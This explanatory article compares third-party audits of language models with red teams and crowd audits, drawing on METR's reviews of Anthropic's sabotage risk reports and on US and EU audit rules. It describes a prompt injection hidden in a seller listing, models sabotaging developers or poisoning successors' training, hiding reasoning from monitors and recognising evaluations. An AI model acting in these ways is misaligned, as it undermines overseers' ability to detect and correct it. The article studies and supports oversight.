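# Third-party audits of large language models compared with red teams and crowd auditing

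## What is a third-party audit, and how does it differ from a red team or a crowd audit?

A third-party audit of a large language model is a systematic examination of the model, or of the company that makes it, by a body that neither built nor operates it. The auditor works to stated criteria and produces a report. Red teams and crowd audits are looser forms of scrutiny. A red team consists of people or programs that deliberately attack a system to find its failures. In a crowd audit, many users or volunteers look for failures, with or without an organiser. Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, a study for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), that people often use auditing, red-teaming and evaluation interchangeably, even when they want quite different things from them.

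A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, then adapt it with smaller sets of examples or human ratings of its answers. The result is a very long list of numbers called weights. Customers almost never use the weights alone, because the company that offers a chatbot adds a hidden prompt with standing instructions, filters that block certain questions or answers, and often tools such as web search. Changing any of these can change how the same model behaves.

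An auditor has to state which version of a model was tested and with which prompt, tools and filters, because a model with the same weights can behave differently depending on its setup. Suppose an online marketplace runs a shopping assistant on a model licensed from a developer. If the hidden prompt stresses closing the sale, the assistant may praise a car seat that it would otherwise describe neutrally. If it has a tool for reading sellers' listings, it can quote the seat's real weight limit instead of guessing. A filter on medical questions may stop it from suggesting a dose of painkiller. Even a finding that specifies the setup goes out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

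### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the most careful definitions so far. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. The paper has more than forty authors, and several work for organisations that test AI models, which gives them a stake in the profession they describe.

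If the marketplace claims that its assistant never recommends recalled products, checking that claim against the sales logs is verification. Asking the assistant a thousand questions and counting the product details it invents is evaluation. Both are assessments, but neither is enough to count as an audit. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence about the organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on the stated information or know that the company meets a standard. A benchmark score can be part of that evidence, but it is not a substitute for the audit.

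People in policy debates still use the term more loosely. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a system. This broad definition is useful for comparing bills but gives little indication of how thorough an assessment was.

### Who counts as a third party?

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes three types of audit, following the convention in other industries. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, or someone it hires, does the audit, typically to check that the seller has kept to the contract. A city that tests a chatbot for bias before buying it would be an example. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, usually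 under existing standards. The company under audit, called the auditee, may pay for it. The paper's own example is a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility.

Other writers define third-party audits differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second-party audits and keeps "third-party" for audits by organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for bodies the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) calls an outside audit "third-party" if the auditor has internal information and a "black box audit" if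 not.

Depending on the writer, the same consulting firm under the same contract can count as a second party, an external auditor or a third party. It seems clearer to ask only whether the auditor built or operates the system, and to treat financial ties and control as a separate matter of degree. Bogen takes roughly this approach, in which an inquiry is less independent the more the developer controls which systems it covers, what questions the assessors may ask and whether the findings are published.

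Third-party auditors are independent of the company but have less access to the model than its internal auditors. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that internal auditors can inspect training data and unfinished versions of a model, which firms often guard as trade secrets. An outsider may see only the finished product's answers.

### What makes an audit formal?

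A formal audit has criteria fixed in advance, a written method, an auditor who answers for the work, and a report. The fixed criteria matter most because they separate an audit from a general look around. The engineering body IEEE, whose definition Raji and colleagues quoted in 2020, describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software and the processes behind it conform to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. Bogen adds that evaluators should set the range of acceptable results before they run the test. Otherwise, an auditor could always pick a limit that the system passes. For the shopping assistant, the auditor might write down beforehand that more than one invented safety detail per 200 answers is a failure.

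The case for a written audit method comes partly from tax auditing. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys in which a fixed, vetted audit procedure was one of the most effective ways to get companies to respect the result and pay their taxes in full. They approvingly call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Accountability is harder, because nobody yet licenses auditors of language models the way states license accountants. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested a licensing system with standard training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that public bodies in the US and the UK oversee financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommendations. They also want it to state the level of assurance, for which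 they propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

One objection to fixing the criteria before an audit is that good criteria for language models may not exist. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish compliance audits, in which the auditor compares a system with set standards, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong. Standards were still missing when they wrote, and one model can serve thousands of purposes, so they concluded that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give adequate assurance. That seems right, but an auditor asking open-ended questions can still decide beforehand which risks to examine, what evidence will count and who will judge it, though the verdict will be less clear-cut than in a compliance audit.

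None of the four conditions requires inside access to the company. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a common academic definition of an algorithm audit as "a method of repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its ..." to draw conclusions about its workings and effects. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this method on three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used a benchmark of faces sorted by gender and skin type and, as Nandi recounts, found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The study had a fixed benchmark, a method that others could repeat, named authors and a published result, so it seems to qualify as a third-party audit.

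Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that oversight by academics, journalists and non-profits is "not conventionally considered" auditing, yet the same paper calls one such study, Gender Shades, an audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve the narrower term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They grant that assessments from outside have value, but worry that serious risks may not be visible in a public product. An academic test of a public chatbot can therefore be a formal audit without being a frontier AI audit.

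### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three grades of access from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its written-out reasoning. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and all internal activity, and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

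Suppose the shopping assistant refuses to discuss a recalled pushchair. An auditor who sees only the assistant's replies cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The model's reasoning text might show which happened, and an auditor with access to the weights could run the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues, however, count training data as white-box access, and Mökander and colleagues extend that term to facilities and staff. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of "white-box access" unless it comes with a list of what the auditor saw.

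### The same chatbot, four ways

Testers using any of these methods look for failure modes, which are repeatable ways a system goes wrong rather than single bad answers. The idea comes from safety engineering, where, as Raji and colleagues explain, designers in fields such as aerospace list a product's foreseeable failures and try to remove them before launch. For example, a shopping assistant has a failure mode if it makes up a weight limit whenever a car seat listing omits one. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) chose shopping assistants for their study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, partly because a fabricated specification can lead straight to a purchase.

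A third-party auditor would draw up a sample of questions across product categories, compare the answers with the listings, apply the limit set beforehand and report whether the assistant passed. With enough access, the auditor would also ask the marketplace's staff what happens after a complaint.

A red team would try to make the assistant fail. Its members might hide an instruction in a seller's listing that tells the assistant to praise a counterfeit charger, then rephrase it until it works. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 15 percent. That rate measures how often the attacks worked and doesn't directly measure how often ordinary shoppers get bad advice. Bogen separates two aims that red teams tend to confuse. Discovering unforeseen harms calls for a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything, while testing a particular safeguard calls for specialists and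 perhaps a strict protocol. Park and colleagues class red-teaming as a form of auditing, which is fair when an auditor uses it as one technique among others. A red team is not conducting an audit if it has no stated criteria and no duty to report to anyone outside the company.

In a crowd audit of the assistant, a wheelchair user might notice that it keeps recommending desks too low to roll under and post about it. Hundreds of other shoppers might then try similar questions, without anyone assigning them the task. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this spontaneous kind of audit with crowdsourced audits, in which researchers hire people online and give each a small part of a plan. The hired testers may know little about where the inquiry is heading, while everyday users decide for themselves what to investigate.

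In a human-AI audit, AI models propose tests, judge answers or draft reports, and people make some of the decisions. Park and colleagues divide the work into tasks they automate, tasks a person does with an AI model's help, and tasks they reserve for people. In their system, one program suggests scenarios to try on the shopping assistant, another flags possible failures, and a third drafts the report, but a human auditor decides what counts as a failure and what to submit.

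These methods differ most in coverage, which is the share of possible failures, across users, system versions and times, that a method could detect. For example, a March audit of an assistant in English cannot detect a fault that appears in Spanish after a June update, however rigorous the audit was. No method comes near full coverage, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

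### Where the idea came from

Algorithm auditing descends more from the "audit study", a kind of social experiment, than from accounting. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. A later version sends employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compares the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing something similar to online platforms, and Mökander and colleagues date the field from that paper. A housing study measured how common discrimination was among many landlords, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets one platform. Sandvig and colleagues also argued that trying a system once or twice is not enough, because platforms personalise what they show and some harms appear only as a statistical pattern across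 many users. The Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney began one well-known audit of this kind after finding her own name next to an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. She tested names systematically and, as Nandi reports, found that Google's advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest such records for names that sounded Black.

This history explains much of the disagreement over terminology. Researchers in the experimental tradition see repeated outside testing as the core of an audit, while people who come from accounting or safety engineering expect records, standards and access to the inside of the organization being audited.

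In 2020, Raji and colleagues brought the engineering tradition into AI companies with a framework for internal audits. They argued that outside audits tend to come after a system has hurt people, while an internal team can still stop a launch. In 2022, Raji and a different group of co-authors objected that proposed laws relied too heavily on audits that companies commission and control, and they drew lessons from finance, food and medicine on how to make outside scrutiny work. According to the 2022 paper, official testers also missed problems, as when the US standards institute NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular face-recognition tests until the Gender Shades audit prompted it to, and so for years missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

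Between those two papers, Shen and colleagues made the case for auditing by ordinary users. Twitter had tested its image-cropping program for bias before using it, yet users noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones, and they began posting test images and checking one another's results. The researchers treated this as auditing in its own right. They argued that some harms show up only in real use, when the people who see them have the background to recognise them.

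Mökander and colleagues then worked out what an auditor of language models should examine, and divided the job into three layers:

- **Governance audits** look at the developer as an organisation. The auditor reviews its management and quality controls, builds a documented trail of how it made the model, and maps who is responsible for what.
- **Model audits** take place after initial training and before release. The auditor tests the model's performance, its robustness to unexpected prompts, its truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract private training data from it.
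- **Application audits** look at a product that someone has built on the model. The auditor checks its intended function against law and ethics and keeps monitoring its effects over time.

For the shopping assistant, the first two layers concern the developer that licensed out the model, and the third concerns the marketplace. Mökander and colleagues argue that the first two matter even though the harm happens in the shop, because some problems, such as badly sourced training data, are best fixed upstream. The third is also needed because good general scores do not carry over to a specialised use. For example, they note that a model can do well on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, and still be unreliable in one field. The results from each layer are therefore supposed to inform the others, so that the marketplace learns about known weaknesses from the model audit and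 the developer receives shoppers' complaints. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should conduct the audits. They want auditors who are independent of the developer and also work closely with it, and they concede that people may reasonably doubt how independent such auditors would be.

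## How is an audit carried out?

An audit begins with decisions about what to test and on what terms. The auditor then gathers evidence, weighs it, lets the company correct factual errors, publishes a report and ideally returns later to check the fixes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, went through most of these steps in 2025 with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though METR calls its work an external review. Anthropic had argued in a report that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, "sabotage risk", which is the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines that argument and describes the review procedure in an appendix.

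### Choosing what to test

An auditor can check a company's claims, compare the company with a standard, or pursue its own questions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments into three types by purpose. A confirmation assessment checks the company's own work, including whether its results support its conclusions. A robustness assessment tests the company's safety claims with different methods, which may include deliberate attacks on the safeguards. In the third type, supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the company lacks. Supplementation is hard to call an audit, since the outsiders are helping with the company's assessment and may have no claim to judge.

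METR's 2025 review mainly sought to confirm claims in Anthropic's own report on Opus 4. The report described nine routes by which sabotage might lead to disaster, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Written claims give an auditor something definite to check, but in this case the company being audited chose them. Anthropic's report did not cover politically biased content or help for novices making biological weapons, so readers can't conclude anything about either from METR's agreement with it.

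If a claim is vague, the auditor may agree with something that no test could contradict. METR objected that Anthropic had not said how complex a "complex" task was, and suggested stating the claim in terms of task length. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

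Auditors could respond by writing the claims themselves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming against their developers, takes this approach. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to say:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
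- The model never tried to do so while in use inside the company.
- The company would detect reasoning about subversion.

These claims are strict enough to fail. A single attempt inside the company would disprove the third.

An audit against a company's own safety framework is a compliance review. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that outside reviews can make companies more likely to keep to these policies and can reassure people inside and outside the firm. It also acknowledges that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. The paper discusses who should conduct the review, what information the reviewers may use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings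 affect development and release, and when the review happens. For each question, it offers a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

A company can pass a compliance review by following a weak framework, so the review's report should state what the framework requires. METR's 2025 review was not a compliance review. Anthropic (2025) presented it as a pilot, having decided that Opus 4 fell below the capability threshold at which the company expected to need such a risk report.

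### Agreeing the scope and terms

The scope sets out which models, which parts of the company and which period the audit covers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is about evaluators who work inside a company. Besides scope, it says the parties need to agree on how the evaluators gather information, when they come and how long they stay, their terms of engagement, what they may disclose and whom they alert to a serious problem.

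Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from tests of one component, since a model can do harm inside the company even if no customer ever uses it. A narrow scope can also hide a gap in an argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, gives an example. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to Claude's use inside the company, and METR pointed out that this assumed bad behaviour would not spread among copies of the model outside the company and then reach the copies inside.

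The terms of an audit matter as much as its scope. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant inside access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR's 2025 non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. METR had an "informal understanding" that the company would use this right to protect confidential information rather than to approve conclusions about risk. An informal understanding is a weak safeguard, although METR did tell readers about it.

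### Choosing a level of assurance

The parties also need to decide how much confidence the audit should give. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that run from AAL-1, the lowest, to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks to a few months and depends heavily on information from the company. An AAL-4 audit is meant to detect deliberate deception by the company.

| Level | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Readiness in January 2026 |
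|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, most of it chosen by the company | Tests and reviews that focus on a particular system | Some faults and unsupported claims about that system, if the company is honest | In use; the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Checks that rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Some company-wide faults that a test of one system would miss | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
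| AAL-3 | Deep enough to take fewer assumptions for granted | Examination of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | More company-wide faults, but not every significant deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to test the company's honesty | The same range, with checks that would expose deception | Significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2025 review seems to fit the first row. It took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October 2025, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic's own documents and answers. Stating the level in the report helps readers, because a phrase like "independently reviewed" could describe any of the four levels.

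### Getting access

Auditors disagree about how much access they need, which depends partly on the claims they have chosen to check. For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its report and a critique of that draft by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. The METR team also received sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and speak to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

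Auditors with inside access must keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but fewer colleagues can check the work. In 2025, METR's core staff could see the material only later in the process.

Good auditors say in their reports when they lacked the access to verify a company's claim, rather than presenting the claim as their own finding. For example, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and METR wrote that it could not directly verify them.

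### Running tests and repeating the company's own

Repeating a test helps show whether a result reflects the model or the way someone ran the test. Full repetition is expensive, so assessors more often repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They need the original prompts and scoring rules, and a nearly identical version of the model. Even then the results may differ, because models can answer the same prompt in different ways and small changes in wording or settings can affect the answers.

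The auditor has to review a test's method to find out whether it measures the right thing, because repeating the test does not show this. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says a test on dangerous germs might measure the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum recommends reviewing the method early, while the company can still change the test. A review can miss coding errors that appear only when someone runs the test, so reviewing the method and repeating the test work best together.

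METR's 2025 review reports no reruns of Anthropic's tests. It drew on METR's earlier measurements of the length of software tasks the models could complete. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the programs meant to detect misbehaviour, on its own collection of examples. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect.

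In the next review, a rerun might have exposed problems that METR instead learned about from Anthropic. The company had reported how well Opus 4.6 did on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the company's other experiments.

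### Reading documents and interviewing staff

Tests alone reveal little about how a company trained its model. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it wanted to rely on. One was that no training had quietly reduced a relevant capability, and another was that METR could see the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

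One item concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down but still act on it. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

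METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, so it could compare those answers with what the employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview may catch a careless answer but is unlikely to expose a dishonest one. METR printed the checklist but could not print Anthropic's answers, so readers can see the questions but have to trust METR's judgement of the answers.

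### Weighing the evidence

The auditor then decides whether the evidence supports the claims. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "holistic review", in which the reviewer follows the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR gave each of Anthropic's main claims three ratings, for the adequacy of the information, the quality of the reasoning and METR's agreement with the claim. It called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a particular claim, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion.

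Rating each claim separately can show disagreements that a simple pass would hide. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims. It thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because of the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

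Checking a claim against its source can change how much weight it deserves. To show that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. METR checked Anthropic's technical documentation and found that five of them had at first called this likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

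The auditor should also say which evidence the conclusion depends on. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor doing the same review before release would not have had that evidence, and might have reached a less confident conclusion.

### Correcting facts and publishing

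Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. In practice, correcting errors is hard to separate from negotiating. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the objections, and some of the issues in the published version were new. The decrease could mean that the review improved Anthropic's report, but METR published only the totals, so readers cannot see most of the issues it withdrew.

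Before an audit report is published, someone must decide what to leave out. METR reviewed the redactions Anthropic proposed and found them reasonable. It considered how much they removed, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and public interest, and whether they affected any points of disagreement. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added a summary of some of the redacted information about differences between its models. Anthropic did not change METR's own text. For audits in general, Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the board, senior managers and, in some cases, regulators.

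### Checking repairs

An auditor can return at fixed intervals or after a major event, such as a new model or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues want both, along with automated monitoring, and want findings to lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. Without a follow-up, readers of an audit report cannot tell whether the company fixed a fault or ignored it.

In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic keep better records of incidents, measure how well its monitors catch known misbehaviour, and test whether its models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. The last problem seems to have persisted. In its next review, in March 2026, METR's main disagreement was again that the models' awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it again asked Anthropic to investigate. It also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool,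 from 10 percent of use to nearly all of it. Percentages like these make it easier to check whether a company has followed a recommendation, because the next auditor can ask for the new figure.

### How METR changed its procedure in 2026

METR published two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 report. The first covers the report Anthropic sent it on 11 February 2026, and the second covers Anthropic's revision of 3 March. METR also listed the issues it removed from the second version: two significant ones, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved. METR (2026) recommends the February version to readers. This is an improvement on 2025 because anyone can now see which objections METR dropped after Anthropic revised its report.

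METR also marked where private information had changed its mind, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR at first had a significant objection to how little the company had said about the scan. METR downgraded this to a minor objection after Anthropic shared more results, including that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those.

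The whole review took about four weeks, compared with ten in 2025. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, but its account of the process mentions no staff interviews. Anthropic could still veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it aimed to limit the company to redactions in future.

During the year, METR moved from reviewing reports on single models to reviewing sections of broader company risk reports. METR's *Updates* list one such review in May, one in October and one in November. For the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and much other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR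 agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reviewed the company's argument and also assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

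METR also began to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March. Because the period was fixed, readers can tell which later models and incidents the findings do not cover.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October 2026 the company began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But the company can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who stay inside a company can follow up a suspicious answer over months, which is difficult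 to do when reviewing a finished document. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar four-month arrangement at OpenAI, also with six people. The terms let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

### What a usable report contains

Readers need to know how an auditor reached a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting this context in standard "audit cards", which cover the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process and any review arrangements. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks evaluators inside companies to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms.

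METR's 2025 review would fill in much of such a card. It names the models and claims it covers, lists the kinds of documents METR saw, and discloses both the single interview and Anthropic's right to review the text. The biggest gap, which METR pointed out, is the company's answers to the checklist. A shorter report that reached the same conclusion without mentioning the gap might have seemed more certain.

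A report that the shopping assistant "passed" would be nearly useless without more detail. A usable report would give the exact setup, the limit fixed beforehand, and the number of invented safety details the auditor found. It would also state who picked the products, whether the marketplace withheld any complaint records, and which changes would make the result out of date.

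## Where do laws and agreements require audits?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but the requirement doesn't start until 2028. Until then, American developers commission such audits by choice or because they promised the White House they would. In the European Union, companies that sign a voluntary code agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, so there is already evidence of how its law works in practice.

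| Rule | Who it covers | Who may audit | Subject of the audit | How often | Publication | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (binding) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Compliance with the Act and with the developer's own safety framework | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | 1 January 2028 |
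| California SB 813 (voluntary) | Auditors who want state designation | Any auditor; designation is optional | Risks of an AI system | No set interval | Auditors report yearly to the state on their methods | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (binding on auditors) | Anyone who sells or conducts certain compliance audits | Registered auditors | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | No set interval | Auditors' registration details | 1 January 2029 |
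| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Qualified independent evaluators | Those systemic risks | Before release, with later updates | A summary, where necessary | August 2025 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | An external auditor or evaluator, with no set qualifications | Whether safety controls work | No date for finishing | Auditors report to a board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
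| New York City Local Law 144 (binding) | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | An independent auditor | Differences in outcome by sex, race and ethnicity | Yearly | Summary of results | July 2023 |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law would probably not cover the marketplace with the shopping assistant, whatever its revenue, because it licenses its model from someone else.

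The Act requires an audit of compliance, and the auditor doesn't have to run new tests on the model. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore doesn't cover racial bias or invented car seat limits.

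The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects its model weights and handles risks from using its models internally. But the developer picks the thresholds and the safeguards, so a weak framework can still comply. The developer must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this doesn't seem to require it to use any.

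Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have worked with experts in frontier model safety. Accountants have such standards, but auditors of frontier models mostly don't. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition calls NIST's voluntary 2023 framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. The first auditors in Illinois will probably have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

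The Act is more specific about the report. The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and the information they reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor. These details would give readers much of what they need to judge an audit.

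Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues suggested a stronger arrangement, in which regulators would sometimes see the full report.

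Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a frank audit report could give the Attorney General initial evidence for a case, although a bad result isn't itself a violation. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For even the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so developers may worry more about bad publicity.

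### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act do not require third-party audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law". The three laws otherwise follow one regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

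Under all three laws, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, disclose information about new models, and report serious safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). A California developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could comply by disclosing that none did.

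California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits. The state has since turned to regulating the auditors.

### California's rules for auditors, and Virginia's study

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for auditors, "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for getting the designation and the procedure for withdrawing it. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, its methods for assessing risk, and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

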